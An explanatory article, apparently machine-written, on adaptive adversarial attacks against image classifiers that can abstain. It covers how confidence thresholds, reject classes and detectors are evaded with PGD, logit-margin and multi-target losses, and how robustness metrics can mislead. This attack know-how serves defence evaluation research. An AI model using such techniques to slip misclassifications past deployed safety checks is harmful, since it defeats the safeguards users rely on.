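# Adaptive attacks on classifiers that can abstain

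## Classifiers that abstain, and why ordinary attacks fail against them

An image classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed list. A selective classifier, also called a classifier with a reject option, can also abstain. The idea goes back at least to Chow (1957), who treated the machine reading of printed characters as a problem in decision theory, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct recognitions. More recently, researchers have proposed abstention as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel them. A system that cannot recover the right label for an altered image might still be able to abstain. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) gives the examples of a patient who would then have further tests and a self-driving car that would come to a controlled stop.

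In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how this defence works and searches for a small change to the input that produces a wrong label without triggering a refusal. Most of the experiments use image classifiers, and many use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

### The predictor and the rejector

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions (f, g). The predictor f maps an input x to a label, and the rejector g maps x to 1 (accept) or 0 (refuse). The user receives f(x) only when g(x) = 1. The rejector usually computes an acceptance score and refuses every input that scores below a threshold θ.

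The simplest acceptance score is the classifier's confidence. A neural network produces one raw score per class, the logits z₁, …, z_K, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The confidence is the largest of these numbers. Geifman and El-Yaniv call it the softmax response, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) still lists it as the traditional baseline. It is useful as long as inputs the classifier gets wrong tend to score lower than those it gets right, even if it is not an accurate probability.

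Two numbers describe performance on unaltered data. Coverage is the share of inputs that the rejector accepts, φ = E[g(x)]. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted inputs:

R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Raising the threshold gives up coverage in exchange for lower risk. In their CIFAR-10 experiment Geifman and El-Yaniv started from a network with about 93.5% accuracy and asked for an error rate of at most 1%. They chose the threshold on roughly 5,000 images, and on another 5,000 the selective classifier made 0.92% errors at 78.6% coverage. Their method also gives a guarantee: the true selective risk stays below a computed bound with 99.9% probability. That guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the images behind the threshold. An attacker's inputs do not, which is why refusal under attack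 needs its own error measures.

The right threshold depends on the penalty for refusing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) sets the penalty at 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right label and c for a refusal, with c between 0 and one half. If the most probable label for x is correct with probability p, the average penalty is 1 − p for answering and c for refusing. Chow's rule is therefore to refuse when p ≤ 1 − c. With c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. The rule is optimal if p is the true probability, but a network only estimates p, and an attacker can change the estimate by changing the input.

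### Where the acceptance score comes from

Published rejectors fall into a few families, and the way to attack one depends largely on its family.

A confidence rejector thresholds the softmax response or a related quantity such as the entropy of the probabilities. It needs no extra training.

Other designs add a "reject" class to the network's list of labels. In *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), the classifier abstains when the reject label scores higher than every other label. Laidlaw and Feizi train a classifier of this type, so a single network learns both how to label inputs and which ones to abstain on.

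Some systems use a separately trained detector, rather than the classifier's own output, to decide when to abstain. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, fit a statistical model to the network's internal activations on normal images and refuse inputs whose activations look atypical. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, use a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on adversarial examples. Their acceptance score is the probability the verifier gives to the label the classifier chose. *SelectiveNet* (2019) is a borderline case because it builds the selection function into the same network as the predictor.

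The remaining family tests whether small changes to the image alter the prediction. Laidlaw and Feizi's baseline runs an attack on every incoming image and abstains if some change smaller than a radius γ alters the label. They expected most natural images to lie far from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, and most adversarial images to lie just past it. To beat an ideal version of this test, an attacker has to push the image more than γ past the boundary, which leaves less of the permitted change for reaching the boundary. The test also takes a lot of computation, because it adds a whole attack to each prediction.

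### How standard attacks work

The perturbation budget ε caps the distance between the original input and the altered one, so that an attacker can't just replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The most common distance is L∞, the largest change to any single colour value. A typical budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, so each colour value may move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs.

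The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the notation of Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, slightly simplified, the attacker keeps a perturbation δ and repeats the update

δ ← P_ε( δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x + δ, y)) )

Here L is the attack loss, y the true label, α the step size and P_ε the projection that brings δ back within the budget. For L∞, the projection clips every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. Despite the name, this version uses gradient ascent on the loss, since the attacker wants the classifier to do badly.

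The usual choice for L is cross-entropy, −log p_y, which grows as the probability of the true label falls. It has a numerical weakness. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the true class's entry, so a very confident classifier gives the attacker a gradient close to zero. PGD uses only the sign, and a small gradient does no harm until the computer rounds it to exactly zero, at which point the attack stalls. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner popularised an alternative in 2017 that works on the logits directly:

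L = max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y

This logit-margin loss is negative while the true class leads and positive once a wrong class overtakes it. Its gradient with respect to the logits does not shrink as confidence rises. In their own attack, Carlini and Wagner cap the margin at a constant κ, so the loss stops rising once the wrong class leads by κ. With κ = 0, it stops rising at the decision boundary.

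Adversarial training uses the same attacks for defence. During training, an attack such as PGD searches for the worst perturbation of each image within the budget, and the network learns to label the perturbed image correctly. This makes the network much more robust, but many attacks still succeed. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with seven such methods and four kinds of data augmentation. Accuracy was between about 81% and 89% on clean images and between about 48% and 56% under attack at ε = 8/255, so a rejector would have to catch errors on roughly half of the attacked images.

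A low success rate can also mean that the attack isn't working properly. Gradient masking occurs when a defence's gradients are useless to an attack although adversarial inputs still exist within the budget. This can happen because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes, or because a step in the defence is random or has no derivative. A hard accept-or-refuse decision is one such step, because its output is flat everywhere except at the threshold. Researchers use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of gradient attacks with different losses and a gradient-free search, to make evaluations depend less on how well someone tunes PGD. Sournac and colleagues used it to obtain their under-attack figures. AutoAttack counts a wrong label as a success, and its standard form does not account for refusals.

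### Three outcomes, one of which serves the attacker

A selective classifier can respond to a perturbed input by returning the right label, abstaining, or returning a wrong label that the rejector accepts. The attacker wants the third outcome, an accepted misclassification, because it is the only one in which someone acts on an error. Abstention only leaves the user without an answer, which might satisfy an attacker who wants to disrupt a service, but that is a different attack. Laidlaw and Feizi's definition of adversarial error requires the same perturbed input to be misclassified and to escape abstention, so an attack fails if it needs a separate perturbation for each.

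The early attacks did not have to avoid rejection. Miller and colleagues complained in 2017 that several well-known ones assumed a classifier that must always choose one of its K classes. An attack that fools the classifier without taking the rejector into account is called oblivious. It can still be white-box with respect to the classifier, with full access to its parameters and gradients. The literature Miller and colleagues drew on called this attacker "zero knowledge", meaning that it has no knowledge of the detector. Kato and colleagues note that attacking the classifier alone is weaker than attacking it and the rejection function together.

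A small example with three classes shows where the difference comes from. The first class is correct, and the rejector refuses any input with confidence below 0.9. The table tracks one image through an attack, with a last row for comparison.

| Input | Probabilities | Confidence | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | 0.97 | 0.03 | −3.88 | Right label, accepted |
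| Attack stops at the first label flip | (0.48, 0.50, 0.02) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.04 | Refused |
| Attack continues | (0.04, 0.95, 0.01) | 0.95 | 3.22 | 3.17 | Wrong label, accepted |
| Two wrong classes tie | (0.04, 0.48, 0.48) | 0.48 | 3.22 | 2.48 | Refused |

An attack that stops as soon as the label changes would report success on the second row, even though the user would never see the wrong label. At the boundary between two labels, the top two classes have equal probability, and since all the probabilities sum to one, neither can exceed one half. A network's outputs change continuously with its input, so the confidence just past the boundary is still close to one half or lower. Any threshold above one half therefore makes the classifier abstain in a strip along every boundary. Charoenphakdee and colleagues use the same arithmetic to show that at most one class can exceed Chow's threshold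 when c is below one half.

To get a wrong label accepted, an attacker has to cross the whole strip. In the example, the wrong class needs a probability of at least 0.9, so the true class can have at most 0.1, and the logit margin has to be at least log 9, or about 2.2. The attack that stopped as soon as the label flipped had a margin of 0.04. Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation are affected most, because they are designed to end next to the boundary.

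The last row of the table shows that running an attack longer is not always enough. It has the same cross-entropy as the accepted misclassification above it, because cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability and ignores how the rest is divided. Its logit margin is also above 2.2, but the classifier still abstains because its confidence in each wrong class is too low. An attack loss has to include the acceptance score in some form to distinguish these two cases.

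Oblivious attacks sometimes succeed, though. PGD normally runs for a fixed number of steps and keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped, so it often produces confident errors without being designed to. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran ten steps of PGD against an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and reduced its accuracy to 0.22%. They then applied a confidence threshold that kept at least 95% of the correctly labelled inputs, but accuracy among the accepted inputs was still only 0.18%. On an adversarially trained network, the same procedure raised accuracy under attack from 53.6% to 57.2%.

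Sournac and colleagues (2026) found similar results with AutoAttack. Three strong adversarially trained networks could answer 26%, 23% and 18% of the attacked images while keeping the error rate among their answers at 5%. Many of the errors were high-confidence, although AutoAttack is not designed to make them so.

An oblivious attack therefore gives at best a lower bound, possibly a very loose one, on what an attacker can do to a selective classifier. If the rejector refuses most of the attack's outputs, the defence may be good, or the attack may have stopped in the strip where refusal was certain anyway. An attack aimed at the acceptance score is needed to tell which explanation is right. Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran one such attack against each of several rejectors on CIFAR-10, at thresholds meant to refuse about 5% of clean images. The plain confidence rejector accepted 99.4% of the successful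 adversarial examples. Their own verifier, which had been trained on attacks of this kind, accepted 57%.

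## How success is measured when the classifier may refuse

Researchers usually evaluate an ordinary classifier under attack by the share of images that an attacker can get mislabelled within the perturbation budget. For a selective classifier, they must also decide how to count refusals. Treating every refusal as an error gives the defence no credit for abstaining, while treating none as an error gives a perfect score to a classifier that refuses everything. Researchers use several compromises, and the same classifier can score well or badly depending on which one they choose.

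### Four error rates

Laidlaw and Feizi keep two separate rates. Let f(x) now stand for the output of the whole selective classifier, which is either a label or the refusal symbol ⊥, and let 1{…} equal 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Natural error is

R_nat = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ]

where the average runs over clean images x with true labels y. Since ⊥ never equals y, refusing a clean image costs as much as mislabelling it. Adversarial error is

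R_adv = E[ max over x̃ within ε of x of 1{f(x̃) ≠ y and f(x̃) ≠ ⊥} ]

Because the rate takes the maximum over permitted perturbations, an image counts if any one of them makes the classifier accept and mislabel it. The unperturbed image is one of the permitted inputs, so a clean image that the classifier accepts and mislabels also counts. Refusing an input, whether clean or perturbed, does not increase the rate.

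A classifier that always abstains has an adversarial error R_adv of 0 and a natural error R_nat of 1. To rule out such a classifier, Laidlaw and Feizi minimise the sum R_nat + λ·R_adv, where a larger λ suits applications in which errors are much worse than refusals.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, combines both kinds of failure in one rate:

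R_rej = E[ max over x̃ within ε of x of 1{f(x) ≠ y or f(x̃) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ]

An image passes only if the classifier labels the clean version correctly and, for each perturbed version, either labels it correctly or refuses. Refusing is therefore an error only on the clean image. Tramèr calls this measure "robust risk with detection". *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) uses "robust error with rejection" for a family of measures that includes this one. Other members of the family also penalize refusing slightly perturbed inputs.

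Standard robust error is the rate used for classifiers that cannot abstain:

R_std = E[ max over x̃ within ε of x of 1{f(x̃) ≠ y} ]

Standard robust error counts every refusal by a selective classifier as an error. If the classifier never refuses, adversarial error, robust error with rejection and standard robust error are all equal.

The following table applies the four rates to ten images. Each entry in the last four columns is the number of images that count as errors.

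| Images | Clean version | Worst outcome within the budget | Natural error | Adversarial error | Robust error with rejection | Standard robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refused | Refused, never misclassified | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Wrong label, accepted | Wrong label, accepted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Right label, accepted | Wrong label, accepted | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Right label, accepted | Refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
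| 2 | Right label, accepted | Right label, accepted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Error rate** | | | **0.2** | **0.4** | **0.5** | **0.8** |

Natural and adversarial error add up to 0.6 because both include the image that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. Robust error with rejection counts that image once, which gives 0.5. The gap between 0.5 and 0.8 comes entirely from the three images on which the attacker can force a refusal but not a wrong answer.

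The weight λ can affect which of two thresholds scores better. Suppose a higher threshold makes the classifier refuse one more clean image but stops it from accepting and misclassifying two adversarial images. Natural error rises to 0.3 and adversarial error falls to 0.2, so the weighted sum improves only if λ is above 0.5.

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) uses another variant. It divides the number of images that have an accepted misclassification within the budget by the number that have any accepted version within the budget. In the example, the result is 4/9, or about 0.44, if the image refused when clean stays refused under every perturbation. Refusing a clean image can shrink the denominator but never counts as an error, so the measure needs a separate limit on clean refusals. The paper imposes this limit through the threshold.

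### Setting the threshold

All of these rates depend on the threshold, which the defender has to choose before the attack. The usual method is to take a validation set of clean images that are not used in the final test and compute the acceptance score of each one the classifier labels correctly. The defender then sets the threshold so that a stated share of these images, called the false-rejection rate, scores below it. Stutz and colleagues set this rate at 1%. Chen and colleagues use 1% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 5% on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

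Both groups hold out 1,000 images to set the threshold. If the classifier labels 900 of them correctly, a 1% rate puts the threshold near the ninth-lowest score. With only nine images, sampling error means the true rate on new images could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. A 5% rate is relatively more precise because it is based on 45 images.

The false-rejection rate counts only clean images that the classifier labels correctly, since refusing misclassified ones is desirable. On CIFAR-10, the threshold that Stutz and colleagues chose for their defence lowered its clean error among accepted images from 10.1% to 6.7%, while refusing only about 1% of correctly labelled images. When they refused 2% or 5% instead, robustness improved only slightly.

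Choosing the threshold after seeing attacked images can make a weak defence look strong. Suppose a threshold of 0.9 refuses 5% of correctly labelled clean images, and an attack produces wrong labels with confidence 0.95. An evaluator who then moves the threshold to 0.96 can report that the classifier refused every attacked image. But the new threshold also refuses more than 5% of correctly labelled clean images. The attacker was also only trying to exceed 0.9, so they had no reason to go past 0.95. With the same budget, an attacker who knew about the new threshold might have reached 0.97.

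In the formulas above, f includes the threshold and stays fixed while the maximum is taken over perturbations, so the attacker acts after the defender has set the threshold. Resetting the threshold on attacked data lets the defender choose it after seeing the attack, which would not be possible in practice. Choosing a separate threshold for each attack causes the same problem, because a deployed classifier must use one threshold for all attacks.

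### Why a detection rate is not a bound

Papers on detectors often report a detection rate. The evaluator generates adversarial inputs with a few known attacks, often oblivious ones, and counts how many the rejector refuses.

The ten images show how misleading that count can be. Suppose an oblivious attack flips the predictor's label on the three images that an attacker could get accepted and the three that an attacker can only push to refusal. It stops just past the decision boundary each time, and the rejector refuses all six. The detection rate is 100%, but robust error with rejection is still 0.5, because three of those images have other perturbations within the same budget that would be accepted and misclassified. Estimating robust error with rejection from this attack alone would give 0.2, the natural error.

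The attacker can also try many times. In the white-box setting, this takes only computation, since the attacker can check each candidate against a copy of the rejector before submitting anything. If the rejector caught 99% of attempts and the attempts were independent, 84 tries would still produce at least one accepted misclassification for 57% of images. Real attempts on the same image are not independent, but repeated attempts still raise the error substantially in practice. Stutz and colleagues ran seven kinds of attack on SVHN, with 84 restarts in total. Against their defence, the best single run gave an error of 23.6% and the next best 13.7%. Counting an image as an error if any run succeeded raised the error to 39.1%. For an ordinary adversarially trained network, the same step raised it only from 52.1% to 56.0%, so the best single run had already found most of the errors. Even the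 error over all 84 runs is a lower bound on the true maximum.

Tramèr gives a way to turn detection results into a bound on robust error with rejection:

R_rej ≤ FPR + FNR + R

FPR is the false-rejection rate on clean images, FNR is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector misses at the same threshold, and R is the error on clean images. The three are added because the detector can reject a clean image or miss a perturbed one, and the classifier can mislabel an image even without a perturbation. One CIFAR-10 detector from 2021 had an FPR of at most 20%, an FNR of at most 19% and a clean error of 5%, which gives a robust error of at most 44%. The sum may overstate the robust error because it may count some images twice.

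But the inequality holds only if FNR describes the strongest possible attack. If FNR is measured on a fixed set of attacks, the right-hand side can be far too low. Tramèr surveyed 14 published detectors and found that the vast majority had no evaluation against adaptive attacks. Researchers had shown that these detectors could detect certain attacks and concluded that they could detect all of them. A few researchers tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr judged these attacks probably too weak to approximate the worst case.

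### The area under the ROC curve

The detection rate depends on the threshold, so some papers instead use the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which does not. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-rejection rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so it is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, chose this measure because the right threshold depends on how a user weighs missed attacks against false alarms. *GAT* (2019), which proposes a detector trained on adversarial inputs, uses it as a more stable measure of performance across a range of thresholds.

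The area under the ROC curve is a reasonable way to compare detectors on the same inputs, but it can be high even when the detector fails completely at the threshold in use. If every adversarial input looks more suspicious than 95% of clean images and less suspicious than the other 5%, the area is 0.95. Yet a threshold set to refuse only that 5% of clean images catches none of the adversarial inputs.

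An adaptive attacker has no reason to make a mislabelled image look more normal once the detector just accepts it, because doing so brings no further benefit at that threshold. A fully successful attack can therefore leave the area under the ROC curve at 0.95. Tramèr excluded detectors from the survey if they were reported with only a single area score, because that score gives no useful bound on robust error. Stutz and colleagues also decline to report the area, since most of the curve covers false-rejection rates that they consider unacceptable.

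*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) measures attack success at a fixed false-rejection rate. An attack succeeds if the classifier returns a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance and the detector accepts the image. The paper reports success rates at false-rejection rates of 5%, a common choice, and 50%, an extreme setting that would roughly halve the classifier's accuracy.

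Bryniarski and colleagues' test of the Honeypot defence shows how much the choice of adversarial inputs matters. This defence plants patterns in a network during training so that attacks drift towards them, and refuses inputs whose internal activations match. An attack that took a single gradient step on the classifier alone reduced its accuracy to 6%, but the detector separated the resulting images from clean ones with an ROC area of 0.994. The researchers then attacked the classifier and detector together. With a budget of about 8/255, they succeeded on every image at a 5% false-rejection rate. At a 50% false-rejection rate, their results table gives a success rate of 92%, but their text gives one above 99.9%.

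The threshold also affected how the two attacks compared. At a smaller budget of 0.01, they were almost equally effective at a 5% false-rejection rate, which a user would be likely to choose, succeeding 99.8% and 100% of the time. At a 50% false-rejection rate, the first succeeded 50.5% of the time and the second 93%.

### Risk-coverage curves

Research on selective classification more often uses the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk (the error rate among accepted inputs) against coverage at each threshold. On clean data, the curve shows how many answers a user would have to give up for a lower error rate. The area under it summarises how well the acceptance score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

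Evaluators usually draw the curve under attack by perturbing each test image once and then sweeping the threshold over the results. Sournac and colleagues do this with AutoAttack, which ignores the rejector, so their curves have the same weakness as any fixed set of adversarial inputs. Their coverage at a 5% error rate also depends on a threshold found from the attacked images and their true labels, so a defender who sets the threshold on clean data could not choose it.

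Sweeping the threshold over the results of one adaptive attack can understate the attacker's success. If the attack targets a threshold of 0.9 and stops at a confidence of 0.95, the curve will show those errors disappearing at 0.96, even if the attacker could have reached 0.99. The evaluator can rerun the attack for every threshold, or search for the misclassified input with the highest possible acceptance score, which is the attacker's best choice at every threshold. Stutz and colleagues do something close to this by keeping, for each image, the most confident adversarial example that any of their attacks found. If the search misses the maximum, the curve can still understate the attacker's success.

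Another difficulty is that an attacker can change the denominator of selective risk, which is the number of accepted images. In the ten-image example, an attacker who gets every available misclassification accepted and leaves the other images alone produces four errors among nine accepted images, a selective risk of 44% at 90% coverage. If the attacker also makes the classifier refuse the three vulnerable images, the same four errors fall among six accepted images, and selective risk rises to 67% at 60% coverage. The user receives four wrong labels in both cases, so adversarial error, which divides by all ten images, stays at 0.4.

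## Attacking rejectors based on confidence or an extra class

With a confidence threshold or an extra reject class, one network supplies both the label and the acceptance score, so ordinary PGD can attack both at once if it has a suitable loss. A separately trained rejector takes more work to attack because, as Kato and colleagues point out, it can refuse inputs that a confidence threshold would accept.

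### The multi-target attack on a confidence threshold

Suppose the rejector accepts an input when the classifier's confidence is at least θ, and θ is above one half. The attacker needs a wrong class j with p_j ≥ θ. Only the predicted label can have a probability above one half, so getting p_j up to the threshold produces the wrong label and the acceptance together. An image has an accepted misclassification within the budget exactly when

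max over j ≠ y of [ max over x̃ within ε of x of p_j(x̃) ] ≥ θ

In 2023, Chen and colleagues built an attack directly on this condition. For each wrong class j, it runs a separate PGD search for

x_j = argmax over x̃ within ε of x of log p_j(x̃)

and then keeps whichever x_j has the highest log p_j. With ten classes, that means nine searches per image. The attacker does not have to choose a weight between mislabelling and acceptance, because there is only one quantity to maximise. The threshold does not appear in the search either, so the same result can be checked against any threshold above one half.

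If the confidence threshold θ is below one half, the attacker has to check which label the classifier returns, as well as whether a wrong class has passed the threshold. With θ = 0.4 and probabilities (0.55, 0.42, 0.03), for example, the second class passes, but the classifier still returns the first, correct label. This problem didn't arise for the defence that Stutz and colleagues tested on SVHN, where the threshold was about 0.6.

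Taking the logarithm makes the search easier without changing which input is best. The gradient of p_j with respect to the logits has p_j as a factor, so it is almost zero on a clean image to which the network gives class j a probability of one in a million. The gradient of log p_j lacks that factor and is 1 − p_j for the logit of class j and −p_i for every other logit i, so each step pushes the target logit up and the others down.

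Lowering the true class's probability is not enough to make the classifier confident in a wrong class. In the earlier example, the two wrong classes tie, with probabilities (0.04, 0.48, 0.48). The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the three logits is (−0.96, 0.48, 0.48), which pushes both wrong classes up equally and leaves them tied. The gradient of log p₂ is (−0.04, 0.52, −0.48), which pushes the second class up and the third down. With ten classes, an attack could bring the true class's probability to zero and still leave a confidence of only 1/9, or about 0.11.

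This weakness often does little harm on an ordinarily trained network, because cross-entropy pushes each wrong class up in proportion to its current probability, so a small lead tends to grow. It does more harm on a network that has learned to spread its probability evenly over the classes on perturbed images.

### A network trained to be unsure

Stutz and colleagues designed such a network using a method they call confidence-calibrated adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training trains the network to be fully confident in the true label at every point within the budget. They suspected that this is why the network's robustness disappears just outside the budget. They reasoned that a network has no sensible way to extend a confident prediction to arbitrary images, but can easily extend an uncertain one.

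Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their normal labels. The other half consists of perturbed images, and for these the target is a mixture of the true label and a uniform distribution over the K classes:

target = w(δ) · (true label) + (1 − w(δ)) · (1/K for every class)

w(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any colour value, and Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, so the weight on the true label falls quickly as the perturbation grows. At a tenth of the budget the weight is about 0.35, which with ten classes gives the true class a target probability of about 0.41. At half the budget the weight is 0.001 and the target is almost uniform. At test time, a confidence threshold should refuse perturbed images while accepting clean ones.

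A small theoretical example shows why this might also help accuracy. The problem has only two possible inputs, which are exactly ε apart and have different labels. Ordinary adversarial training trains the classifier to be confident in both labels at both points, and the best classifier under that objective gets the rarer input wrong. Under the mixed target, a perturbation of size ε has a uniform label, so it doesn't favour either class. The clean half of the batch then determines the predicted class at each point, and the best classifier makes no errors.

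To find perturbed images for training, the method maximises the probability of the most likely wrong class:

max over k ≠ y of p_k(x + δ)

Stutz and colleagues used the same objective to attack the finished network, but they had to modify PGD because the objective jumped up and down from step to step. They added backtracking, which applies a step only if it improves the objective and otherwise reduces the step size. They also added momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's direction, and kept the best point from the whole run rather than the last one. Attacking this network took up to 1,000 steps, compared with at most 200 for an ordinary adversarially trained one.

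The starting point mattered too. On SVHN, the best single run began at the unperturbed image. A likely reason is that the training makes confidence almost flat over much of the permitted region, so the attack has no useful gradient there. The usual random start adds independent noise to each of an image's 3,072 colour values, so the largest change is nearly always close to ε, where the training target is uniform. Stutz and colleagues instead drew the size of the starting perturbation at random, which puts some starts close to the clean image.

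Their objective has another weakness that backtracking doesn't fix. At each step it maximises the probability of whichever wrong class is currently most likely. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the clean image has a probability of 0.02 for "dog" and 0.01 for "deer". If the search for "dog" gets stuck at 0.7, the attack fails, even though "deer" could have reached 0.95. The multi-target attack would try both. Stutz and colleagues knew of earlier targeted attacks that maximised confidence, but they considered an untargeted one better suited to their defence.

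### The re-evaluation of 2023

Chen and colleagues retrained the same defence and compared the two attacks. The table gives robust error with rejection, which is 100% minus the robustness they report. The smaller budget for each dataset is the one used in training.

| Dataset | Budget | PGD with backtracking | Multi-target attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 11.5% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 14.7% | 24.5% |
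| SVHN | 8/255 | 35.9% | 54.7% |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 37.7% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 61.8% | 91.2% |

The SVHN rows are the most informative. Under PGD with backtracking, doubling the perturbation budget raised the error by less than two percentage points. This could mean either that the network's confidence stayed low outside its training budget, as its designers intended, or that the attack was stuck. The multi-target attack showed that PGD had been stuck, because it found accepted misclassifications for most of the images that had seemed safe.

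Chen and colleagues did not test the parts of their attack separately, so it is less clear which one made the difference. Besides targeting each class and using the logarithm, they tried three step sizes and several starting points. This comes to at least 27,000 gradient steps per image on SVHN and CIFAR-10, compared with about 10,000 for their run of PGD with backtracking.

The comparison also makes the original evaluation look weaker than it was. Stutz and colleagues had combined seven kinds of attack, and Chen and colleagues reran only one of the attacks from that evaluation. On CIFAR-10, the full set had already produced an error of about 68% at a budget of 0.03, which is slightly below 8/255, and 92% at 0.06. The multi-target attack added little to that. On SVHN, the full set had produced an error of 53% at 0.06, far below the later 91%. The two groups trained their own networks, chose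 different thresholds and used different error measures. Chen and colleagues' measure also counts refused clean images, which were about 8% of the SVHN test set. These differences don't seem large enough to explain the 38-point gap.

So the defence's main claimed advantage, robustness to larger changes than it saw in training, did not hold up on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, it had shown little of this robustness to begin with, and at the training budget it did worse than an ordinary adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold, which had an error of 50%. MNIST was the exception, with an error of 24.5% at the larger budget, while the adversarially trained network failed on every image. Chen and colleagues tested only L∞ budgets, so they did not recheck the 2020 results for other distances. These include results under an L2 budget, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation,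 where Stutz and colleagues had reported an error of 29% on SVHN, compared with 99% for ordinary adversarial training.

Even the multi-target attack missed some images. When Chen and colleagues combined it with AutoAttack on SVHN at 16/255, the error rose from 90.9% to 94.5%.

### Losses for an extra reject class

A reject class adds one more logit, z_a. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker has to push the logit of some wrong class above both z_y and z_a.

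The ordinary logit-margin loss is a poor objective for attacking a classifier with a reject class because it treats that class as another wrong answer. Suppose the logits are 1 for the true class, 3 for the only wrong class and 4 for the reject class. The margin is 4 − 1 = 3, which normally indicates a successful attack, but the classifier rejects the input.

Laidlaw and Feizi devised four replacements in 2019. In the formulas below, z_w is the largest logit among the wrong classes, leaving out the reject class, and t is the current step out of T:

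- Abstain loss: z_w − max(z_y, z_a)
- Sum loss: z_w − (z_y + z_a)
- Interpolated loss: (1 − t/T) · (ordinary margin) + (t/T) · (abstain loss)
- Switched loss: the ordinary margin for the first half of the steps, then the abstain loss

The abstain loss is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded. In the example it is 3 − 4 = −1, as it should be for a refused input. The sum loss does not have this property:

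| Logits (true, reject, wrong) | Outcome | Ordinary margin | Abstain loss | Sum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 3) | Refused | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| (−5, 4, 3) | Refused | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| (1, 4, 5) | Wrong label, accepted | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Lowering the true logit from 1 to −5 raises the sum loss from −2 to 4, but the reject class still wins. The last row is a successful attack, yet its sum loss is lower than that of the rejected input above it. An attack can also raise the sum loss without changing any of the probabilities, since subtracting 10 from every logit adds 10 to the sum loss.

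Chen and colleagues extended their multi-target attack to classifiers with a reject class by maximising log p_j for each class j that is neither the true class nor the reject class. This objective is reasonable but no longer matches the attacker's goal exactly. An input with probabilities of 0.10 for the true class, 0.46 for the reject class and 0.44 for the wrong class scores higher than one with 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, even though the classifier rejects the first and mislabels the second. They took a reject-class defence that other researchers had designed for certified training, retrained it with PGD, and tested the attack on it. The retrained network rejected no clean images on MNIST or SVHN and only about 2% on CIFAR-10, so the test provides little evidence about classifiers that make real use of abstention.

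### Three ways for the attack to fail

Laidlaw and Feizi needed strong attacks for training as well as for testing. Their training method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), minimises

−log p_y(x) + λ · ℓ(x̃) + η · ‖∇ₓ(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i)‖₁

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the clean image. The last one penalises networks whose margin changes quickly with the input, which improved the results on new images. In the middle term, x̃ is a perturbed image, and λ is again the weight on adversarial error. The loss ℓ has to be low if the network either labels x̃ correctly or abstains on it. They tried two versions:

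ℓ₁ = −log(p_y + p_a)

ℓ₂ = (−log p_y) · (−log p_a)

Maximising ℓ itself to find x̃ was prone to gradient masking, and training often failed to converge. The formula for ℓ₁ suggests that vanishing gradients are the cause. The gradient of ℓ₁ with respect to each wrong class's logit is that class's probability. When the network is almost certain that it should either give the right label or abstain, all those probabilities are close to zero, and so are the gradients with respect to the logits for the right class and abstention. The four losses above avoid this problem because they use logits directly.

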